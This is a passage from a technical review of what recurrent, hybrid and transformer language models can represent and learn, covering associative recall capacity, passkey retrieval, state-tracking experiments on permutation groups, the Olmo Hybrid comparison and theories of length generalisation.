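The lower bounds don't show how much of its state a trained model manages to use. To measure this, Peng and colleagues trained two-layer RWKV-7 models on associative recall with many queries per text. They report the best result from three learning rates:

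| Numbers in the state | 64 pairs in 512 tokens | 128 pairs in 1,024 tokens | 256 pairs in 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 98.43% | 95.01% | 72.93% |
| 16,384 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 94.97% |
| 32,768 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98.97% |
| 65,536 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Doubling both the number of pairs and the size of the state leaves the accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.01% and 94.97%. The number of pairs the model can recall therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the state's size.

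The smallest model starts to fail when it is storing far less than its state could hold. At 16 bits per number, the state could hold 131,072 bits, but Peng and colleagues estimate that it stores about 4,481, or 0.547 bits per number. They count 24 bits for each of the 186.7 pairs the model recalls, 12 for the key and 12 for the value, since there are 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values. This estimate may be too high, because the query supplies the key and the state needs only enough information to select the right value. Counting 12 bits per pair gives 0.27 bits per number.

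Interference between keys explains much of the gap. Each layer of the smallest model has a single 64 × 64 state, which can hold at most 64 orthogonal keys. With 256 pairs the keys must overlap, so a query returns the right value mixed with small amounts of other values.

Suppose that plain linear attention stores 256 pairs of random keys and values, each of length 1, in one such state, and that the model compares the result of a query with all 4,096 possible values. By a rough calculation, the right value scores about 1, give or take 0.25. The wrong values' scores are scattered around 0, but there are so many of them that the highest is typically about 0.97. The model would therefore pick the right value only slightly more than half the time. RWKV-7 does better, at 73%, and a state four times as wide almost eliminates the problem.

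Recurrent models can recall very well when there is little to store. On MAD, a set of small synthetic tests, RWKV-7 scored 100% on recall both with and without distracting tokens. A transformer scored 86.8% with them and 94.1% without, in earlier work that Peng and colleagues cite. On fuzzy recall, a harder version, RWKV-7 scored 43.2% and the transformer 29.8%.

In the 2026 Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues tested index lookup with short programs that list some bits and then retrieve one by its position. Their transformer was nearly perfect at every length. A purely recurrent model built from Gated DeltaNet layers fell from 83.2% accuracy with 64 bits to 67.6% with 128; guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes the decline to the model's bounded state, but 128 bits would fit in eight 16-bit numbers, so the state was big enough and the model had not learned to use it for this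 task.

### Finding one phrase in a long text

Passkey retrieval tests whether a model can keep one piece of information for a long time. The text repeats a single sentence, with a key phrase somewhere among the copies, and the model must return the phrase. Peng and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 did this perfectly up to 19,600 tokens and began to fail beyond 20,600. The 2.9-billion-parameter model was perfect up to 35,000 tokens.

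Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on sequences of 128,000 tokens. The smaller model became reliable up to 29,000 tokens, with failures at around 40,000. The larger was reliable up to 30,000 and failed at around 50,000. They describe both results as improvements, but the larger model had been perfect up to 35,000 tokens before fine-tuning, so its gain is less clear.

The size of the state can't explain these limits, because the text contains one sentence and one phrase, and the larger model's state could hold millions of random tokens. The model has to select the phrase for storage and preserve it through tens of thousands of later updates, after pretraining on texts of only about 4,000 tokens. A test on long books also suggests that training matters. RWKV-7 models trained on one dataset, the Pile, kept making good predictions deep into the books, while models with the same architecture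 trained on a larger dataset got worse after about 10,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models trained on the larger dataset had overfitted to the length of their training texts.

Longer training might therefore greatly raise the passkey limit, but training cannot remove the limit on copying random text.

### What attention and recurrence can do together

A hybrid model combines attention and recurrent layers, so it can use attention for recall and recurrence for state tracking. Merrill and colleagues proved that it can also solve a problem they call state-based recall, which neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input is a string of bits, five pointers to positions in that string, and a sequence of swaps between the pointers. The model must return the bit that the first pointer refers to after all the swaps.

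Suppose the bits are 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 and the pointers are $a=3$, $b=2$, $c=4$, $d=6$ and $e=8$. Swapping $a$ with $c$ and then $c$ with $e$ leaves $a=4$, so the answer is the fourth bit, 0. A program does the same when it swaps variables and then uses one to look up an item in a list.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow the swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ. A recurrent model can't keep the bits once the string is long enough, and this half of the result needs no conjecture about circuits. A hybrid can use its layers in either order:

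- If recurrence comes first, it follows the swaps and finds that $a$ is 4. Attention then fetches the fourth bit.
- If attention comes first, it fetches the bits for all five pointers, which are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Recurrence then applies the swaps to these five bits and returns the first of them.

A single switch between layer types is therefore enough. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether further switches would let a hybrid compute more.

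They also showed that when polynomially many blank tokens follow the text, transformers whose attention averages over the best matches recognise exactly the languages in TC0. With the same padding, hybrids can recognise every language in NC1. In the proof for hybrids, Barrington's theorem lets the attention layers write the problem on the blank tokens as a list of swaps of five objects, and the recurrent layers carry out the swaps.

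Padded hybrids can evaluate Boolean formulas. Padded transformers can't if TC0 and NC1 differ, and recurrent models can't when the operators come before the values they apply to. Such a formula can begin with thousands of ANDs and ORs, all of which the recurrent model would have to store before reading the first 0 or 1. The blank padding tokens don't help because they come after the formula and contain nothing about it. It is unknown whether hybrids can evaluate formulas without padding.

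Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on state-based recall. The hybrid was almost perfect at every length they tested, up to 128 bits and 128 swaps, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse as the problem grew.

### How Olmo Hybrid compares with a transformer

The Allen Institute for AI designed Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model, for comparison with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens and the rest attend to the whole text. Olmo Hybrid replaces the limited layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, so one full-attention layer follows every three recurrent layers. Its cache still grows with the text, but only in a quarter of the layers.

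Gated DeltaNet layers have more parameters than attention layers with the same settings. To compensate, the developers reduced the number of heads from 32 to 30 and gave each head keys of 96 numbers and values of 192. The resulting model has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and trained slightly faster in early tests. The recurrent layers also allow negative eigenvalues, which are necessary for swaps.

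The developers trained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It needed 49% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to reach the same prediction loss on web text. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and multiple-choice science questions (67.4 against 64.0), but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). After a further stage of training on selected data, it was ahead in all four areas, though by only 0.8 points on code.

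The recall results depend on the length of the text. RULER is a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks on long inputs:

| Model and position method | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

YaRN adapts the attention layers' position codes to longer texts, while DroPE removes the codes after most of the training. The released hybrid uses DroPE and leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. When both models use the same position method, the lead is 6.0 points, so more than half of the gap comes from DroPE. Merrill and colleagues suggest that DroPE suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already keep track of order, but they don't report a version of Olmo 3 that uses DroPE.

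Olmo 3 does better at 4,000 tokens, where its limited attention windows cover the whole text, and the hybrid does better on texts longer than those windows. The benchmark therefore shows that recurrence is a good replacement for attention with a limited window. It doesn't show that recurrence is better than full attention, because both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers.

To see whether the savings would hold at other sizes, the team trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models with between 60 million and 1 billion parameters. They fitted the loss of each type with

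$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. A difference of 12% in $B$ is larger than it looks. If the other terms are equal, the hybrid needs $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$ times fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

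The full fits project savings that rise from a factor of about 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion, a size far outside the range of the data. The fit predicted the loss of the finished 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3%. At a training budget of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the predicted losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

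The purely recurrent models also had a lower loss than the transformers for the same amount of computation. This complicates an earlier finding by Simran Arora and colleagues, who attributed most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent models and transformers to poor recall. Newer recurrent layers may have improved enough in other ways to make up for poor recall, at least against a transformer whose attention windows are mostly limited. Average loss is a poor measure of recall, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact detail from far back.

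Other large models that mix attention and recurrence include Mamba-2-Hybrid, Samba, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. The largest models that Merrill and colleagues list use up to 9 billion parameters per token, and training runs have reached 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, unlike Olmo Hybrid, don't allow negative eigenvalues in their recurrent layers, so the proof about state-based recall doesn't cover them. When Merrill and colleagues removed negative eigenvalues from their small hybrid, it still looked up bits perfectly, but its accuracy on state-based recall fell to 57% at the longest length, not far above guessing.

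## What trained models do on state-tracking tasks

Researchers test the theory by training small models on state-tracking tasks. Some tests use sequences as long as those in training and others use longer ones, and the same model's accuracy can differ greatly between the two. In one experiment, transformers computed parity almost perfectly up to the training length of 40 symbols but did no better than guessing on longer sequences.

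### Three groups of 60 elements

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues compared three tasks that differ in difficulty. Each uses a group with 60 elements, and after each token the model must report the product of the elements so far.

- $A_5$ contains the even permutations of five objects. Its word problem is NC1-complete.
- $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$ combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. The order of the tokens matters, but the group is solvable, so the problem is in TC0.
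- $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is addition modulo 60, where order makes no difference.

The training data always included all 3,600 sequences of two elements, which make up the group's whole multiplication table. For each sequence length, the team looked for the smallest number of layers that reached over 90% accuracy. A sequence counted as correct only if every answer in it was right. Reaching 90% on 20-token sequences therefore takes about 99.5% accuracy per token if errors are independent.

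A one-layer nonlinear network and a one-layer variant of S4 with dense, token-dependent transition matrices both passed at every length tested, on all three groups. On $A_5$, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts. Transformers needed at least as many layers as the other two and often more, although the theory places all three in TC0.

These three models also needed more and more layers on $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$, which constant-depth circuits can solve. Merrill and colleagues suggested that the models may be able to compute only part of TC0, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but be hard to learn. For Mamba, the later theorem about non-negative gates supports the first explanation. When a sequence contains only the identity and an element that undoes itself, tracking the state is a parity problem, which Mamba can't solve at every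 length. The same argument applies to $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$, where adding 30 twice changes nothing, but Merrill and colleagues report a growing need for layers only for the two groups where order matters. The theorem is about unlimited lengths, so it can't explain why $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ differed from those groups at the lengths they tested.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with RWKV-7 and raised the threshold to 95%. RWKV-7 did better than transformers, Mamba and S4, and slightly worse than classical recurrent networks. Peng and colleagues consider this result consistent with their proof that a constant number of layers is enough.

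The trained models can't be using the constructions in that proof, though. The one-layer method for swaps doesn't apply because $A_5$ contains no swaps, which are all odd permutations. The four-layer method would need a table with about $6\times10^{18}$ keys for an alphabet of 60 tokens, even if it tracked the five objects separately.

### Parity and arithmetic beyond the training length

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The tasks were parity and arithmetic modulo 5, with and without brackets. For example, the answer to $2-3-3\times2$ is 3, because $-7$ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. A score of 0 means accuracy no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table gives the best of three runs, with the median in brackets.

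| Model | Parity | Arithmetic, no brackets | Arithmetic, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 (0.003) | 0.031 (0.018) | 0.067 (0.064) |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.787 (0.124) | 0.178 (0.163) |
| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.095 (0.066) | 0.123 (0.116) |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.241 (0.214) | 0.116 (0.098) |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 (0.010) | 0.314 (0.214) | 0.194 (0.162) |
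| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 (0.999) | 0.971 (0.826) | 0.260 (0.227) |

The parity results agree closely with the theory. Mamba and DeltaNet both solve parity only with negative eigenvalues, and allowing them adds no computation.

Results on arithmetic without brackets also largely match the predictions. Mamba's real diagonal matrices can't produce the rotations that counting modulo 5 requires, but DeltaNet can. DeltaNet had three layers for this task, one more than addition modulo 5 needs in theory.

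Arithmetic with unlimited nesting of brackets is not a regular language, so no recurrent model with a fixed number of bits can solve it at every length. Grazzi and colleagues say that negative eigenvalues substantially improved both models on both arithmetic tasks, but Mamba's best score on arithmetic with brackets fell from 0.123 to 0.116 when negative eigenvalues were allowed.

A score can depend heavily on the training run. sLSTM, a nonlinear network, reached 0.787 on arithmetic without brackets in its best run, but its median was 0.124. Its developers had reported a perfect score, which Grazzi and colleagues couldn't reproduce. Width may also have mattered, because the sLSTM that Grazzi and colleagues trained on arithmetic used vectors half as wide as those of Mamba and DeltaNet, and had one head while DeltaNet had four.

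### Swaps, larger moves and extra reflections

Grazzi and colleagues also trained models to follow five objects, using 1.6 million sequences, mostly of 32 tokens. They varied which permutations could appear as tokens:

- When every token was a swap or the identity, one layer of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully. Five layers without them worked only slightly beyond the training length.
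- When tokens could move up to three objects, all models did much worse, but five layers with negative eigenvalues still coped well with longer sequences.
- When all 120 permutations could appear, no model got a whole sequence of even 30 tokens right.
- When three blank tokens followed each of the 120 permutations, five layers with negative eigenvalues worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

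Mamba did poorly in all four versions, with or without negative eigenvalues.

The blanks let DeltaNet make up to four reflections for each permutation, as the theory requires, but the earlier layers must still carry the permutation forward to the blanks. One of the three training runs with blanks failed to reach good accuracy.

The failure of the five-layer models without blanks is harder to explain, because four DeltaNet layers can provably run any finite automaton. But the proof uses eigenvalues outside the range from −1 to 1, so it doesn't guarantee that these models could have done the task.

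A one-layer model with a freely learned, dense 32 × 32 matrix for each token can represent all four versions, but its accuracy also sometimes fell quickly as the sequences got longer. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that the learned matrices slightly stretched or shrank the state at each step, so part of it grew very large or faded over a long sequence.

DeltaProduct removes the need for blanks by applying several reflections per token. After training on sequences of up to 128 permutations, a single layer stayed accurate on sequences of up to 512 if it had enough reflections per token. Two were enough for all permutations of three objects, and four were needed for all permutations of five, consistent with the general theorem. Two were also enough for all permutations of four objects and for the even permutations of five, because both groups behave like rotations in three dimensions.

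Measurements of a layer trained on permutations of four objects suggest that it learned to use these rotations. In one head, both removal strengths were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, so both steps were nearly exact reflections. Three directions also accounted for over 95% of the variation in that head's keys, as expected if the head were rotating a three-dimensional object. These measurements are much stronger evidence than accuracy alone that training can find a solution known from theory.

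Adding layers helped less than adding reflections per token. With one reflection per token, tracking three objects took three layers, although two are enough in theory, and five layers were not enough to track four objects. Models with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 failed even at the training length, including when they used several reflections per token.

Mishra and colleagues compared M²RNN, their nonlinear layer with a matrix state, to other recurrent models on tracking permutations of three objects. They trained the models on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 512. M²RNN and GRU, an older nonlinear network, stayed at 99.5% accuracy or above at every length. Gated DeltaNet failed to learn the task even with negative eigenvalues. Gated DeltaProduct with two reflections was nearly perfect up to 256 tokens and then got worse.

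Ungated DeltaProduct stayed accurate up to 512 tokens on the same group, so a lack of reflections doesn't explain this decline. The gate is one possible cause, since it can make the state fade, but the two experiments may also have differed in training. The M²RNN result is a good test of length generalisation, but it gives little evidence about harder forms of state tracking, because the group of permutations of three objects is solvable and its word problem is in TC0.

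### Paths through graphs and products of matrices

In 2026, Merrill and colleagues trained models on problems that they had used to separate nonlinear networks, linear networks and transformers in theory. The 70,000 training examples had sizes from 1 to 100, where size is the number of nodes in a graph or matrices in a product. They then tested the models on sizes 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300. All the models had two layers and vectors of 256 numbers.

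| Task | Sizes up to 100 | Sizes 101 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted graph connectivity | All models do well | Nonlinear network nearly perfect; RWKV-7, DeltaNet, Mamba and transformer much worse |
| Product of 3 × 3 matrices modulo a prime | Nonlinear network, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet nearly perfect; Mamba and transformer poor | The three successful models get moderately worse; Mamba and transformer still poor |
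| Product of 3 × 3 integer matrices | Nonlinear network, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet nearly perfect; Mamba well below them | The same three remain nearly perfect; Mamba improves but stays well below; transformer drops sharply |

The pattern matches the theory, in which connectivity is L-complete and linear networks are limited to PNC1. But the test graphs are much simpler than those in the general problem. Merrill and colleagues number the nodes from 0 to $n$, split them at random into two sets and draw an edge from each node to the next higher one in its set. The model must determine whether a path leads from 0 to $n$, which is true exactly when both nodes are in the same set.

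These graphs allow a shortcut. Nodes $i$ and $i+1$ are in the same set if there is an edge from $i$ to $i+1$, and in different sets otherwise. A path from 0 to $n$ therefore exists exactly when an even number of the nodes before $n$ lack an edge to the next node. With the sets $\{0,2,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$, for example, three nodes (0, 1 and 3) lack such an edge, so there is no path from 0 to 4.

A model that can recognise an edge to the next node only has to compute parity, which RWKV-7 can do in theory. The conjectured limits of linear networks therefore don't explain why RWKV-7 failed on these larger graphs. Merrill and colleagues take the result as evidence that recurrence helps a model learn rules that work at new lengths. That fits the nonlinear network's success, but RWKV-7, DeltaNet and Mamba are recurrent too.

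The modular matrix task is a cleaner test of state tracking. All its matrices are invertible, so every one of them affects the final product. The number of possible products is finite, so the task is to run a finite automaton, though a large one. Modulo 3, for example, there are 11,232 invertible 3 × 3 matrices. RWKV-7 and DeltaNet learned the task with two layers, while the general proof uses four.

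The integer task's random matrices make it easier, even though the entries of the product can grow without limit. Each matrix entry is $-1$, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%. By a short calculation, at least one matrix in 41 has three rows that are equal up to sign. Multiplying by such a matrix turns the first row of the product into a multiple of one fixed row. After that, the only earlier information the model needs is whether that multiple was zero.

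The model only has to determine whether the top left entry of the product is zero, so the size of the multiple doesn't matter. A random product of 100 matrices contains more than two of these resets on average. This may be why the successful models performed better on the integer task than on the modular one, where no matrix can cause a reset. The task also differs from the PNC1-complete problem in the theory, which is to determine whether the entry is positive.

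The paper's main text gives a training learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 64 examples, but its appendix gives 0.0003 and 128. Training stopped early once a model reached 100% accuracy at the training sizes in three successive checks. Models that learned quickly may have had less training than the others, which could affect how well they handled larger sizes.

### Evidence from code and ordinary text

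If state tracking matters in practice, models that are better at it should be better at predicting code. Grazzi and colleagues tested this by training DeltaNet models with and without negative eigenvalues, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Negative eigenvalues improved predictions on code and mathematics, including on texts longer than those in training. On held-out web text, the models with negative eigenvalues did about as well as those without them or slightly worse. The smaller model's average score on common language benchmarks hardly changed, from 46.1 without negative eigenvalues to 45.8 with them.

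In the compression tests by Peng and colleagues, the gains are also largest on code. Recent Python and C++ files are about 9% smaller when compressed with the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 than with the three-billion-parameter RWKV-6, which has only diagonal transitions. The improvement is between 2% and 4.5% on news, fiction, scientific papers and Wikipedia. But they also changed the training data, partly to improve performance on code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new transitions.

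RWKV-7 compresses code less well than transformers of similar size. It reduces Python files to 5.16% of their size, while Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both reach 4.15%. On fiction, RWKV-7 does better than both. The code result shows that other differences between models can easily outweigh a theoretical advantage in state tracking. Attention may not be the cause, since the transformers also trained on about three times as many tokens.

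Mishra and colleagues compared architectures more directly by training them on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Among purely recurrent models with about 410 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.70 for Gated DeltaNet, 22.92 for M²RNN, 22.93 for Mamba-2 and 25.80 for GRU. GRU had the worst perplexity of the four but had tracked three objects perfectly, a task that Gated DeltaNet had failed to learn.

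Memory explains much of GRU's weakness. Mishra and colleagues separated the effects of a larger state and a gate by adding them to a simple nonlinear network:

| Gate | Numbers in the state | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,360 | 33.45 |
| Yes | 1,360 | 26.95 |
| No | 86,016 | 26.41 |
| Yes | 86,016 | 22.97 |

They conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the size of the state. On this measure, however, the gate alone helped almost as much as the larger state alone.

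M²RNN was more useful in combination with attention. A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet with seven billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them active per token, had a perplexity of 13.51. Replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer with M²RNN reduced this to 13.07, and replacing five reduced it to 12.85. M²RNN's state is only a third as large as Gated DeltaNet's, so extra memory can't be the reason. Mishra and colleagues credit its more expressive nonlinear update. But better state tracking isn't the only possible explanation, because a hybrid with Mamba-2, which can't compute parity at every length, reached 13.10, close to the 13.00 of a hybrid that used M²RNN for all its recurrent layers.

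Tests on longer code are also inconclusive. At seven billion parameters, all three purely nonlinear models scored higher than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on two code-completion tasks. On the task that involves completing code within a whole repository, M²RNN scored 19.3 and Gated DeltaNet 7.9. At 410 million parameters, however, Gated DeltaNet beat M²RNN and GRU on both tasks.

BabiLong comes closer to testing state tracking in ordinary language. It scatters the sentences of simple stories through long texts, many of them about people who move around and carry things. The hybrid with M²RNN had the highest average at 44.8%, against 42.2% for the transformer and 40.9% for the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. Without attention, M²RNN scored 37.6% and Gated DeltaNet 41.6%, the reverse of their order on the permutation task.

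The individual BabiLong scores don't follow the theory either. On questions that require three facts from the story, the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 19.2% and the one with M²RNN scored 11.6%. On questions that require two facts, the M²RNN hybrid scored higher, with 14.3% against 6.9%. The transformer scored 96.9% on simple negation, and none of the other models scored above 66.5%. These tasks also require a model to find the relevant sentences and interpret the question, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it failed to track the state.

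## What an existence proof says about learning

The four-layer proof shows that some setting of RWKV-7's weights runs any given finite automaton. To conclude that a trained RWKV-7 will track state, one needs four claims:

1. Some weights compute the function.
2. Such weights exist at the size and precision of real models.
3. Gradient descent finds them from realistic training data.
4. The weights it finds also work on inputs longer than those in training.

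The proof shows only that suitable weights for simulating an automaton exist, and doesn't cover whether training can find them. Its lookup table grows exponentially with the size of the automaton, and it needs a fading factor that the released models can't produce, so its weights fit a real model only for small automata, if at all.

An impossibility proof applies to any weights that training finds, but only for inputs of unlimited length. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, proved that one diagonal layer with finite precision can track a group only if the order of the tokens makes no difference, which excludes the permutations of three objects. Yet Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained a one-layer Mamba with negative eigenvalues on sequences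 of up to 60 tokens, and it tracked three objects with at least 90% accuracy on sequences of 100. The theorem implies only that the model must fail at some greater length.

If a model fails at a task that an existence proof shows it can represent, the failure must have some cause other than an inability to represent the task. Nonlinear networks can run any automaton, but those that Shakerinava and colleagues trained failed to track the even permutations of five objects. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues had found that a one-layer nonlinear network learned this task easily, so the different results must come from something in the training.

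### Why transformers find parity hard to learn

Softmax transformers can compute parity in theory, but they rarely learn a solution that works on long strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with average sensitivity. This is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For strings of $n$ bits, this average is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt n$ for majority and 1 for returning the first bit.

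When attention averages over $n$ tokens, flipping one of them typically changes the result by about $1/n$. To compute parity, a transformer has to magnify this change until it reverses the answer. It can do so with large weights, or with a normalisation step that divides by a very small number. Either way, longer inputs need more magnification, and a slight change in the weights can make the answer wrong.

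Let $\Delta(\rho,n)$ be the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction, and let $s_n$ be the average sensitivity. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of width $d$ and outputs of 1 or $-1$, Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \Delta(\rho,n)\ \ \ge\ \ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n}{n}\;-\;L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

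For parity, the right side is close to 1 if the transformer is wide. A model that always outputs 0 would be just as far from the correct answers. For majority, $s_n/n$ shrinks to zero, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

The length goes to infinity before the change in the weights goes to zero. Even a tiny change therefore makes the model fail at parity on long enough strings, but at any fixed length a small enough change is harmless. This explains failure on longer inputs better than failure at the training length. Hahn and Rofin also measured fragility in transformers trained on 4 to 30 bits. Fragility rose steadily with length for parity and hardly at all for the less sensitive functions.

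Writing out the parity after each bit removes the difficulty, because each step then depends on only the previous parity and one new bit. Fragility stayed low even at about 300 bits. Chain of thought can therefore make a task easier to learn even when the transformer could represent it without the extra steps.

The theorem describes the loss around a solution, but not how training reaches it. It also covers only transformers in which every position attends to the whole input. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for models that process input from left to right, as most language models do.

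*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) shows that, except in one degenerate case, the weights of a linear recurrent network that best fit the training data are never isolated, so the data can't determine the weights. Some of this freedom is harmless, since changing the coordinates of the state changes the weights but not the output.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

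*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised learner will succeed on longer inputs for a large class of tasks. The paper describes this class with C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet some condition, adds, subtracts and compares these counts, and combines the results with *and*, *or* and *not*. In the version for transformers with position codes, it can also refer to positions at a fixed offset and to the position modulo a fixed number.

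For each length $n$, the learner considers transformers that are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens and picks one whose complexity is nearly the lowest. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformers are correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens once $n$ is large enough. This is because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some training input once $n$ is large enough.

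The bounded-window lookup table from the four-layer proof belongs to this class because it uses only fixed offsets and the position modulo $m$. Parity is outside the class, and so is deciding whether the last symbol other than $e$ was a $b$, although a two-state automaton can decide this and a gated recurrent layer can do so by overwriting one stored value.

Circuit classes do not capture this difference, since all of these tasks are in TC0. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes the same point about a wider set of tasks in TC0, on which length generalisation varies in line with whether the task can be expressed in C-RASP.

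Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages using strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages for which the team had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which it had proved none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

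The guarantee is still far from describing real training, because it assumes a learner that is given every input up to half the length and fits them all perfectly. Huang and colleagues also give no practical estimate of how large $n$ must be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a later extension, C\*-RASP, that also relies on an idealised learner.

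### One mechanism for all lengths

Transformers also need far more data than recurrent models to learn state tracking at the sequence lengths they are trained on. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to search for the smallest sufficient training set for each task. When trained with only the final answer as feedback, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples to learn parity on strings of up to 10 bits, while an LSTM (a nonlinear recurrent network) needed 21 and a linear recurrence with dense matrices needed 27. On strings of up to 20 bits, the transformer failed even with the largest training set, while the LSTM needed 64 examples and the linear recurrence needed 38.

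The team then compared training one model on all lengths with training a separate model for each length. For addition modulo 5 with written steps, a single transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate transformers together, so learning some lengths evidently interfered with learning the others. With both recurrent architectures, a single model needed far fewer examples than the separate ones, unless it had to write out all the partial sums after reading the input, which strains its memory.

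The models that shared what they learned across lengths were the ones that worked on longer inputs. A recurrent layer applies the same update at every token, so an update learned on short strings can also work on long ones. This is an advantage in learning, separate from any difference in what the architectures can represent.

### Solutions that training misses or abandons

For three objects, Shakerinava and colleagues constructed an exact solution with two diagonal layers, which keep the same two counts as the shortcut for the car on a circular road. They then trained such models on sequences of up to 60 tokens, using 27 combinations of settings with three random starts each. None reached 90% accuracy at 100 tokens. Chung and colleagues later trained one such model that succeeded at 100 tokens but not at 200.

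When Shakerinava and colleagues started training close to the exact solution, the model learned the task and stayed accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. A model of ordinary size and precision can therefore represent the solution, and training can converge to it, although training from a random start did not.

*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a small set of experiments, where training moved away from an exact solution. The model was a single layer that makes several reflections per token, like DeltaProduct, and also adds a new term to its state at every token. After training on 32 tokens, it tracked the position of one of five objects perfectly at that length, but its accuracy at token 512 was 20%, no better than guessing. Without the added term, the same model was 100% accurate at token 512.

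Removing the added term from models that Howe had already trained with it restored accuracy at token 512 in 18 of 20 models across four tasks, provided they had no more reflections per token than the task required. The reflections in these models had learned the automaton, but the added term had lowered accuracy. When training began at the exact solution with the added term at zero, the term grew and accuracy at token 512 fell from 100% to 23%. Howe suggests that the term grows because training rewards larger output scores and only the added term can lengthen the state, since reflections preserve length.

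In the four-layer construction, the last layer writes to its state only at the first token. Nothing in ordinary training makes a model stop writing. But the added term, which brings new content into the state, can't fully explain failures on longer inputs. DeltaProduct has this term and stayed accurate at four times its training length, and Howe's model failed to count modulo 3 at token 512 even without it. A language model needs the term anyway to take in new content.

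*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes another cause, which is that long texts lead a model into states it never encountered in training. Starting some training sequences from the final state of another sequence allowed language models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens to generalize to 128,000. Howe argues that unfamiliar states can't explain why a model moves away from an exact solution, since a model that starts at that solution already passes through the right states.

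### Errors that a linear state can't correct

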